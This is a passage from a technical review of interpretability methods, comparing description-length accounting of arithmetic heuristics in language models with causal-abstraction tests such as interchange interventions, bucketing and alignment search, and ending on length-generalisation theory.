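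ARC's published progress since January concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs. The method tracks how activations are distributed at each layer, using their averages, covariances and higher-order statistics. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It works because different neurons in a wide random network are nearly uncorrelated, so the statistics it leaves out are small.

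Training can create the correlations that such a method leaves out. ARC's *Competing with sampling* had already warned that the method may fail when training or an adversary sets the weights, and that recurrent networks would be much harder because they reuse their weights. The network with 432 parameters is both trained and recurrent. ARC has also published methods for random products and launched a public contest, but the contest is also about random networks.

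### The bit count for addition

No one seems to have applied surprise accounting to arithmetic in a language model. A rough calculation is still useful, because it shows what a list of heuristics would have to achieve. It rests on these assumptions:

- The task is to add two whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000. There are 501,501 such problems if 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count separately.
- Before any explanation, all 1,001 possible answers are equally likely, so each answer costs about 9.97 bits.
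- The network gets 5% of the problems wrong, with no pattern in which ones or in the wrong answers it gives. Llama 3 8B has this error rate across all four operations with operands up to 300, and its rate on these sums may differ.
- The list has 3,200 rules, one for each neuron in the addition circuit for operands up to 300.
- Each rule costs 50 bits. For a range rule, this covers about 19 bits for the two endpoints, 4 for the type of rule and the quantity it applies to, and 13 for each of two average activations.
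- The attention heads and early layers that supply the rules with information cost nothing. So does the link from a rule's condition to the answers it promotes.

The last assumption favours the list, perhaps by a lot.

A table of the network's answers takes about 5 million bits (501,501 answers at 9.97 bits each). The usual algorithm for addition takes a few hundred bits and predicts 95% of the network's answers correctly, which leaves 25,075 errors. Identifying the problems where these errors occur takes about 143,600 bits, and recording the network's answers to those problems takes another 249,900, for a total of about 393,500.

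The list takes 160,000 bits to write down. It beats the algorithm only if it removes about 41% of those 393,500 bits by predicting the network's mistakes. If it predicted some mistakes exactly and raised no false alarms, it would have to predict about 44% of them. The result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Bits for the errors | Share the list must remove |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 393,500 | 41% |
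| The network errs on 3% of problems | 247,400 | 65% |
| The network errs on 1% of problems | 90,500 | Over 100%, so the list can't win |
| Each rule costs 30 bits | 393,500 | 24% |
| Each rule costs 100 bits | 393,500 | 81% |
| 93% of wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 | 324,600 | 49% |

The last row uses a result Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-J. If the same were true here, one sentence would save about 69,000 bits, which is more than it takes to state 1,300 rules. A list of rules should therefore be compared with the best short description of the errors, not with the assumption that they are random.

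The row for a 1% error rate shows a more basic problem. If a network used a bag of heuristics to add almost perfectly, the schoolbook algorithm would score better than a correct description of all its heuristics, even though the network doesn't use that algorithm. Like any measure based only on outputs, the count needs a further test to exclude explanations that don't match the network's internals. ARC excludes them by requiring estimates to be deduced from the network's structure, but admits that it has no formal definition of this requirement.

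ARC's stopping rule is hard to apply here too, because nobody knows how much of the optimisation in a language model's training went into addition. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, but eight billion 16-bit weights take up 128 billion bits, over 25,000 times the size of the table.

### Explaining the accuracy or explaining the answers

In ARC's circuit example, an explanation has to account for all 256 outputs, but in AlgZoo it only has to account for how often the network is right. This difference disappears for a circuit that always outputs TRUE, but it is very large for a network that makes mistakes. If the adding network gets 5% of problems wrong, for example, an explanation that it adds correctly except for random errors would account for how often it is right, but not for which problems it gets wrong or what it outputs on them.

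| What the explanation has to account for | Bits still unexplained |
|---|---|
| How many problems the network gets right | About 9 |
| Which problems it gets right | 143,600 |
| Every answer it gives | 393,500 |

About 9 bits remain in the first row because the number of random errors would vary by around 150 either way. The explanation in that row does well on accuracy only because it contains the 5% figure. ARC also noticed that an explanation could simply include the number it is supposed to explain, and suggests testing the estimate on many related questions chosen at random. For addition, we could pick first operands at random and ask how accurate the network is on each, over all possible second operands.

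To explain the accuracy, a researcher would have to derive it from the votes. Suppose the strengths and spacing of the rules could be used to show that the right answer leads the strongest wrong answer by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The lead would then be negative on about 5% of problems. This would explain why the network is right 95% of the time without identifying any problem it gets wrong, and it might take far fewer than 160,000 bits. So a bag of heuristics could have a full explanation in AlgZoo's sense while its individual mistakes remained unexplained.

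An account of the network's accuracy alone would leave out much of what Nikankin and colleagues set out to describe. Individual mistakes could be accidents of training, but the trained network doesn't make them at random. Given the same problem, the same weights produce the same scores, and the rules are supposed to describe how.

### Do bits measure understanding?

A low total doesn't mean that a person can follow the explanation. ARC accepts this. It expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and it wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead of a person. That may be enough for estimating how often a network fails. But people who want to understand how a network adds also need an explanation they can follow, which the total doesn't measure.

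The total also depends on the language of the explanation. Specifying that the final gate is OR takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. The schoolbook algorithm takes a few hundred bits in a language without addition and almost nothing in one that has a plus sign. By a standard result in information theory, the lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. A translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference to a total of 393,500, but it far exceeds the 40 bits for the smallest AlgZoo network. The result also covers only the shortest possible descriptions, which nobody knows for a bag of heuristics. A code that wastes 20 bits on each of 3,200 rules adds 64,000 bits to the total.

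Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a partial reply to both objections. They divide the cost of an explanation into separate terms:

$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L(\text{interpretation})}_{\text{relating the parts to human concepts}}$$

The representation cost covers each part of the network and how the parts connect, and a computer can calculate it once someone has chosen an encoding. The interpretation cost is the effort of expressing what the parts do in terms people understand, and it depends on who those people are. Breaking a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it lowers the representation cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion.

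Their example is a small network that uses 64 input features to classify animals and their colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the network. The last column of the table shows the results with 64 bits for each box or wire instead.

| Description of the network | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total, 16 bits per box or wire | Total, 64 bits per box or wire |
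|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,240 |
| Animal and colour parts share a component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,304 |
| Animal and colour parts are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,176 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact code lengths assigned to wires and parameters matter less than which description is shorter overall. That holds for the last two rows, where separating the parts saves both wires and parameters and so gives a shorter description whatever lengths are assigned. But the first two rows change places when wires are given longer codes. This suggests trusting a ranking only if it stays the same across a range of reasonable codes. For addition, the algorithm is shorter than the table under any reasonable code, but the algorithm and the list are too close to rank.

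The framework also removes the schoolbook algorithm's unfair advantage. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, so an explanation can't make up for being wrong by being short. In the stricter version of this requirement, the description of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. The schoolbook algorithm fails because it doesn't describe the neurons. The list then only has to be compared with other descriptions of the same neurons, such as the wave formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J. That formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or 216 bits at 8 bits each, compared with 50 bits for a rule. The rule is shorter, but nobody has checked whether it would meet the same tolerance.

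The reply to the objection about human understanding is weaker. Separating out the difficulty of interpretation makes it explicit, but Gauderis and colleagues don't measure it. They propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to find easier, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as people would, then shortening the representation always makes the explanation better overall. Experiments with people would be needed to test whether a code does this. The code in their own example doesn't rank descriptions this way.

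They also acknowledge that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of a human reader. A computer can add up the 3,200 votes in a single sum in a fraction of a second, while a person would need hours, but the list is 160,000 bits long for both of them.

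## What does causal abstraction require when different inputs are handled differently?

A short explanation that predicts most of a network's answers, such as the schoolbook algorithm, may not describe what happens inside the network. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether it does. A researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the small model has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

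### Swapping one value inside a sum

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this test to a network that adds three whole numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $P = X + Y$ and then adds $Z$. This two-step procedure is the high-level model. The researcher also has to specify which part of the network stores $P$, which is called the alignment.

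To test the hypothesis on one pair of problems, the researcher runs the network on 3 + 9 + 7 (the source) and saves the contents of that part. They then run it on 4 + 2 + 8 (the base) and overwrite the same part with the saved contents. In the high-level model, the same swap changes $P$ from 6 to 12, so the answer changes from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20. The swap succeeds if the network also answers 20, which is wrong for both original problems. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It uses the same operation as activation patching, but requires the network to give one particular answer.

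A single success can still mislead, as we can see by working out the answer for each value that the swapped part might hold.

| What the swapped part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 14 |
| $X$ | 13 |
| $Y$ | 21 |
| $Z$ | 13 |
| $X+Y$ | 20 |
| $X+Z$ | 12 |
| $Y+Z$ | 20 |
| $X+Y+Z$ | 19 |

The answer 20 fits $Y+Z$ as well as $X+Y$, because the first and third numbers are each one lower in the source than in the base. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree:

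$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ after the swap, $H_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's answer, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Exact causal abstraction requires a match for every permitted intervention, so an IIA below 1 means the high-level model is at best an approximation.

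The network may spread $P$ over many neurons, so researchers usually find the alignment with a method called distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation of the internal vector and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the network's vectors for the base and the source, and the matrix $R$ picks out $k$ rotated coordinates, the new vector is

$$h_b + R^{\top}(R h_s - R h_b)$$

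Training adjusts $R$ to make as many swaps as possible succeed, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

### From three numbers to one sum

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it solved this addition task perfectly. They tested seven high-level models in each of its 12 layers. Each of these models has one intermediate value, which is a single number ($X$, $Y$ or $Z$), the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

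Up to layer 4, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. The change between these layers was gradual, and every causal model with a partial sum had an intermediate IIA. Of the three two-number sums, $X+Y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use $X$ but not $Z$ when it reaches $Y$.

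The model whose intermediate value is the complete sum had perfect IIA in every layer, even the early ones, where no addition had happened. This is because replacing everything the network has stored about the three numbers makes it output the source's answer, whether or not it has added them yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. It is always faithful because it doesn't specify how the network gets from the numbers to the sum.

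Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a hypothesis has an IIA of 70%. The hypothesis could be exactly right about 84% of inputs, with swaps succeeding only when both inputs are among them (0.84² ≈ 0.7). The network could also have two routes, one for 82% of inputs and one for 18%, with swaps succeeding within a route and failing between routes (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.7). Or every swap could have a 70% chance of success, in which case the hypothesis may not describe the network correctly on any input. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and this distinction is what an explanation most needs to get right when a network treats inputs differently.

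### Giving different inputs different models

Pîslar and colleagues solve this by combining several high-level models and assigning each input to one of them. In their illustration, the network computes $X+Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3 and $Y+Z$ first if $X$ is between 4 and 6. Inputs with $X$ above 6 are assigned to the trivial model. On each input, only the variables of the assigned model are active.

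The trivial model always passes, so a researcher could make any combination perfectly faithful by assigning every input to that model. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a combination's strength, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. To find strong combinations, they test every pair of the 1,000 inputs in both directions under each model and set a minimum IIA. An algorithm then builds up the largest group of inputs it can find on which a single model reaches that minimum, removes the group, and repeats the search on the rest. It assigns any leftover inputs to the trivial model.

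In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations were stronger than single models when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but had no advantage at 0.8. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates 64 logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". When perfect faithfulness was required, single models covered at most half of the inputs. One combination covered 75% and another 88%, or about 56 of the 64 inputs. At 0.8, single models covered every input.

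The result at 0.8 shows that lenient thresholds can mislead. If one swap in five may fail, a hypothesis with a single route can pass on a network that uses several, because the failures on inputs that take the less common routes stay within that limit. Anyone who claims to have explained such a network should therefore report strength at several levels of faithfulness, including 1.

### Finding where a hypothesis holds

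Combining models requires several initial hypotheses. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, instead start with one imperfect hypothesis and look for the inputs on which it works. They draw a graph with a point for each correctly answered input, and connect two points if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. If every pair in a group is connected, the group is called a clique, and the hypothesis holds exactly on its inputs. Because a single failure would break up a clique, they accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and call them buckets.

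Their simplest example is a GPT-2 small network trained on a logic task. It receives six symbols and has to evaluate the formula

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

Here $o_1$ and $o_2$ are true if certain pairs of symbols differ, $o_3$ is true if a third pair matches, and $\land$ and $\lor$ mean "and" and "or". The network is right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis that contains only the final answer, $o_5$. They found a place in layer 7, before the end of the input, that seemed to store $o_5$, with an IIA of about 0.78.

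Bucketing split the inputs by whether $o_1$ and $o_2$ both hold. When they don't both hold, $o_5$ is the same as $o_3$, so a place that stores only $o_3$ seems to store the final answer on those inputs. If the place stores exactly $o_3$, and $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half of the time, a swap fails only when the source's $o_3$ is false (probability 0.5) and $o_1 \land o_2$ holds for exactly one of the two inputs (probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375). The expected IIA is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. So a hypothesis can correctly predict the results of about four in five swaps even if it is wrong about which variable the place stores.

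Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \land o_2$ to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found that this variable splits into $o_1$ and $o_2$. They had now recovered the whole formula, starting from only the final answer.

They also trained classifiers to predict an input's bucket, to test whether the buckets apply to new inputs. For the logic task, one classifier used the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$. Another used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal vector into a few active features from a large collection. Both could predict the bucket of unseen inputs.

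The method also worked on Gemma 2 2B, Google's open language model. Each prompt contains ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the fact's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected overall, but the buckets separated facts near the beginning or end of the list, where the hypothesis worked, from those in the middle, where it failed. A classifier using only a fact's position put the first three facts and the last one in the good bucket. On new prompts, 90% of swaps in this bucket succeeded, and 81% of pairs were connected. With sparse autoencoder features, these figures rose to 98% and 97%.

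On a harder task, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country or time zone. The best alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out examples. By bucketing, they found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder in which most swaps failed. They conclude that the alignment doesn't capture language in general.

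I think the 98% is even weaker evidence than they suggest. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer "English" unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. The logic task has the same problem in the bucket where $o_1$ and $o_2$ both hold, because every answer there is "true". A high IIA within a bucket supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it comes from swaps that should change the answer.

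### Many rules voting on the same input

Combined models and buckets are designed for networks that take one route on some inputs and another on others, but in a bag of heuristics, many rules are active on the same input. For 226 − 68, the toy bag used a range rule, a last-digit rule and a remainder rule together, so assigning the problem to any one of them would misdescribe the computation. Sorting problems by their full set of active rules wouldn't help much either. Twenty rules allow over a million combinations, while there are only 90,601 additions with operands up to 300. Many buckets might contain a single problem, which would turn the explanation back into a table.

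A better high-level model has a variable for each rule and adds up their votes. The score of a candidate answer $c$ on an input $x$ is then

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_r w_r\, m_r(x)\, v_r(c)$$

where $m_r(x)$ is 1 if the condition of rule $r$ holds and 0 otherwise, $v_r(c)$ is 1 if the rule promotes $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_r$ is the strength of its vote.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) builds a model of this general kind for questions about lists of facts. It proposes that language models use three mechanisms at once: a positional mechanism that uses the fact's place in the list, a lexical mechanism that uses the word mentioned in the question, and a reflexive mechanism that uses a direct pointer to the answer. To separate them, the paper uses pairs of prompts designed so that each mechanism leads to a different answer after a swap.

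| Place in the list | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Suppose the researcher copies the internal vector at the last token from the source run to the base run. If the model uses position, it should answer "jam", the second item in the base list. If it looks up Ann, it should answer "ale". If it follows a pointer to the source's answer, it should answer "pie". If the swap does nothing, the answer stays "tea".

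With 20 facts in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the language model's behaviour in the middle. There, the positional signal was spread over neighbouring items, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in one model with learned weights, which reached 95% agreement with the language model's next-token probabilities. Li and colleagues' buckets show where the positional hypothesis fails on such lists, and the combined model also describes what the language model does there.

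In a similar test for arithmetic, the output would depend on what the swapped neurons encode. Suppose we swap the last-digit votes from 97 − 26 = 71 into the toy bag's run on 226 − 68. The range rule (150 to 180) and the remainder rule (2 on division by 3) keep their votes, but the last-digit votes now go to numbers ending in 1. Only 161 gets all three votes, so the model would output 161. It would instead output 71 if the swapped neurons encoded the complete answer, or 158 if they encoded nothing relevant.

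No one seems to have reported such a test on the arithmetic heuristics in a language model, and it would be harder than the example suggests. Different neurons promote answers that end in 8 and answers that end in 1, so a researcher would have to swap whole groups of neurons together. Causal abstraction also requires the variables to occupy separate parts of the network, but Nikankin and colleagues found that one neuron can match several rules. Swapping neurons to change the last digit could therefore also change the effects of rules about range or parity.

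Some swaps would also create combinations that no number satisfies, such as votes for even numbers together with votes for numbers ending in 1. The high-level model then needs accurate weights to predict which candidate wins, so these swaps are a good test of the claim that rules add their votes, particularly if the researcher compares all the scores and not only the winner. If the votes add up and later layers don't react, swapping two families together should change the scores by the sum of their separate effects. As with circuit completeness, however, there are far too many combinations to test them all.

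### Redundant causes

When more heuristics support an answer than are needed to produce it, they raise an old philosophical problem about causation. An effect is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient for it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Preemption occurs when one cause produces the effect but a backup would otherwise have produced it, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, so methods based on simple ablations probably miss many components.

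Bags of heuristics have a milder form of overdetermination. In the earlier example, where 158 has ten votes and its strongest rival has six, no single vote is sufficient, but any seven of the ten are. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that formal theories of causation deal with such cases by letting us change some variables while holding others fixed. If we switch off three of the ten rules, 158 leads by only seven votes to six, and removing any one of the remaining seven creates a tie, so each rule's contribution becomes visible in the answer.

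This is a reason to use joint interventions, not a reason to reject interventions in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that every theory that defines causes through interventions has to deal with overlapping and redundant causes, and that suitable control conditions can help. With a weighted-vote model, researchers can also predict redundancy by calculating from the weights which removals should leave the answer unchanged.

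However, redundancy makes IIA too easy to satisfy. Suppose a researcher's high-level model includes an eleventh rule favouring 158 that doesn't exist in the network. Without this rule, the high-level model still predicts 158, by ten votes to six. Removing the neurons that supposedly implement the rule doesn't change the network's answer either, so the test counts as a success. The same would happen with any number of imaginary rules. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the size of the lead or by testing combinations in which the rule should decide the answer.

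### Can enough buckets make any hypothesis fit?

A researcher who is free to divide up the inputs could discard every failure. In the extreme case, each input has its own group, and the hypothesis can't fail because the group contains no other input to swap with. Pîslar and colleagues' algorithm also chooses its groups using the same swaps that it then scores, which favours the hypothesis.

One reply is that large buckets are unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose we have 1,000 inputs and each pair is connected at random with probability one half. The largest group in which every pair is connected would have only about 15 members, so a bucket with hundreds of inputs would be strong evidence of real structure. But a large bucket can still be uninformative, for example if its inputs all have the same answer.

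Predicting each new input's bucket is a better safeguard, because the researcher has to choose the bucket before seeing whether the swaps succeed. The results for lists of facts pass this test. Among the new prompts that the position rule grouped together, 81% of pairs were connected, compared with 24% in the original graph.

The way the classifier makes its predictions matters too. "The question is about one of the first three facts or the last" is part of an explanation, because a person can apply it and ask why it holds. The sparse autoencoder features predicted the buckets better, but a classifier built on them may itself need explaining. For the cities, Li and colleagues found that the most important features were only loosely related to the languages.

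We can also penalise an explanation for the number of bits it needs to assign inputs to buckets. Listing which of seven models applies to each of 1,000 inputs takes about 2,800 bits, while a rule such as "if $X$ is at most 3" takes only a few. An explanation that needs the long list records where each model works without giving a general rule for it.

Even a predictable set of buckets can leave out the part of the behaviour that a bag of heuristics is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues remove every input that the network gets wrong before they draw the graph, to separate failures of the hypothesis from failures of the network. This is reasonable for diagnosing a hypothesis, but the resulting buckets don't cover inputs on which the heuristics' votes add up to a wrong answer.

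### How flexible can the alignment be?

Even without buckets, a researcher could make a hypothesis fit by adjusting the alignment. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits maps that bend and stretch the network's internal space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm, under some fairly weak assumptions:

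- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different internal vectors.
- In every layer, there is some internal vector that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest that this can happen because each internal vector identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do after a swap and select a vector that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

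Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In another experiment, linear maps were much less successful in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This difference seemed to show where the network stores certain values, but it disappeared with flexible maps.

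The obvious reply is to limit the map's complexity. In a language model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be.

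Held-out data also helps here. The flexible maps failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, so they had not captured a general way of using names. A researcher can also train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the IIA is equally high there, the score isn't evidence about what the trained network learned.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps also have problems. A linear map can connect a direction that only records something about the input with another that controls the output, even if the network never connects them. The paper's thought experiment is a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is "man" or "woman" but has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

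For example, suppose the first coordinate records gender (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and the second controls the verb (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"). The base sentence about a man has the vector (−2, −1), and the source sentence about a woman has (2, −1). If we swap only the component along the diagonal (1, 1), the base vector becomes (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The model never uses gender to choose a verb on its own, but the swap makes it look as though the woman's gender made the verb plural.

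Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real language models, including in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Suppose one direction separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and another adds 10 to the answer. A map could combine them and make it look as if the network carries, even if it doesn't.

Accounts based on heuristics are partly protected against this, because a researcher can specify which neurons implement each rule before swapping any. No map is trained, so training can't create a connection between unrelated directions. This test is stricter, since swapping neurons directly generally gives lower scores than using a learned map. The researcher can still choose how loosely the rules match the neurons, and should therefore decide this before testing.

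### When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Limits on buckets and maps still don't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 different circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

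They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each could be located. They found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

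XOR makes it unusually easy for different descriptions to agree by chance, because it has only four basic inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and one true-or-false output. Arithmetic has far more inputs and possible answers, so each swap can rule out more hypotheses. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it. When they searched only the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

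One reply they discuss is that several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network, so there may be no need to choose. Another is to pick the simplest explanation, but this has limited use because many candidates were equally simple, and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

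The number of explanations that remain also depends on which alternatives the researchers test. In Li and colleagues' logic task, the formula $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$ always gives the same answer as the one they recovered. They conclude that the network doesn't use this alternative, but they report alignments only for the variables of their own formula. Searching for $o_1 \lor o_3$ and $o_2 \lor o_3$ as well would make the conclusion much safer.

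For addition in language models, the main competing explanations are rules and waves, and a well-chosen swap could help distinguish them. Suppose a neuron is labelled "the result ends in 8", and its activation is replaced with the one from a problem whose result ends in 7. The neuron's contribution to the answer should disappear if it follows a strict rule, but mostly remain if it follows a wave of period 10. Swapping in activations from results ending in 3 might change the final answer in the same way under both explanations, so even a high IIA on those swaps wouldn't show which is correct.

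## Must a complete explanation say where the heuristics stop working?

The numbers in an addition problem can be arbitrarily large, but a network has a fixed number of neurons and layers and stores each value with limited precision. No network can add all numbers, whatever method it uses, so the claim that a network adds always needs a qualification. People disagree about how much of that qualification belongs in the explanation.

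The issue arises even with small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues leave out results that need more than one token, which for Llama 3 are those of 1,000 or more. Of the million additions of two whole numbers below 1,000, 499,500 have sums that large. In 700 + 608, for example, each operand is a single token but the answer isn't.

### Running out of resources and running out of rules

A network that adds column by column may run out of something its method needs, such as positions for the digits, precision or layers. This is a resource limit, and the same method would give the right answer with more of that resource. A bag of heuristics can fail with plenty of resources left, because no heuristic promotes the right answer or because the heuristics together promote a wrong answer more strongly. This is a coverage limit, and extra precision wouldn't remove it because the network needs different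 heuristics.

*Position Coupling* (2024) gives an exact formula for a resource limit. It proves that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add correctly when matching digits share a position label. If the network's internal vectors have $d$ coordinates, with $d$ at least 21, each operand can have up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits. That is two digits for $d = 21$, 1,022 for $d = 37$ and over a million for $d = 57$. The proof constructs the network by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find it. But anyone who knows the method and $d$ also knows how long the numbers can be.

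A bag of heuristics has no comparable formula, and it can fail in the middle of the range as well as at the end. Counting the heuristics that match a problem doesn't show where it will fail either, since the problems that Llama 3 8B gets wrong match more heuristic neurons on average than the ones it gets right.

Resource limits also depend on the task. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that transformers add two integers adequately at both low and standard precision, but do significantly worse at low precision when they add many numbers or multiply. So a network's numerical precision isn't enough to determine which problems it can solve.

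The two kinds of limit can look the same from the outside, in which case telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism. For example, a network might pass a carry through one column per layer and fail when the carry must cross more columns than there are layers. If every layer does the same thing, adding layers would extend the method, so this is a resource limit. If each layer has its own rules for particular columns, an added layer would need new rules, so this is a coverage limit.

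### What is proved about longer inputs

The theory of length generalisation studies when a transformer trained on short inputs also gets longer ones right. Without position labels, one setting of a transformer's weights defines a function on inputs of any length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) describe such functions in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops and forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

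"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

Researchers trained transformers to count from one number to another. Networks whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. But on ordinary addition, accuracy was no better than chance once problems were five or more tokens longer than in training. A program for addition has to find the matching digits and write the first digit of the answer before it has dealt with the carries. The researchers therefore marked matching digits with letters and had the network write the answer backwards. Most networks trained on numbers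 of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological, meaning that they use it to predict which tasks generalise and don't claim that the weights carry out the program. So a correct prediction of a network's success doesn't establish the network's mechanism. They also don't expect perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths.

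In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a theorem. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts.

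The theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length $n$, a learner picks a transformer $T_n$ that matches the target function $f$ on every input of length up to $n/2$. Among all such transformers, it has to be nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalises depth, precision and large weights. If a C-RASP program that uses positions only in certain limited ways computes $f$, then there is some length $N_0$ such that

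$$T_n(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } n > N_0 \text{ and all } x \text{ of length at most } n$$

The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and every wrong one eventually makes a mistake on an input the learner has seen, so only correct algorithms remain beyond $N_0$.

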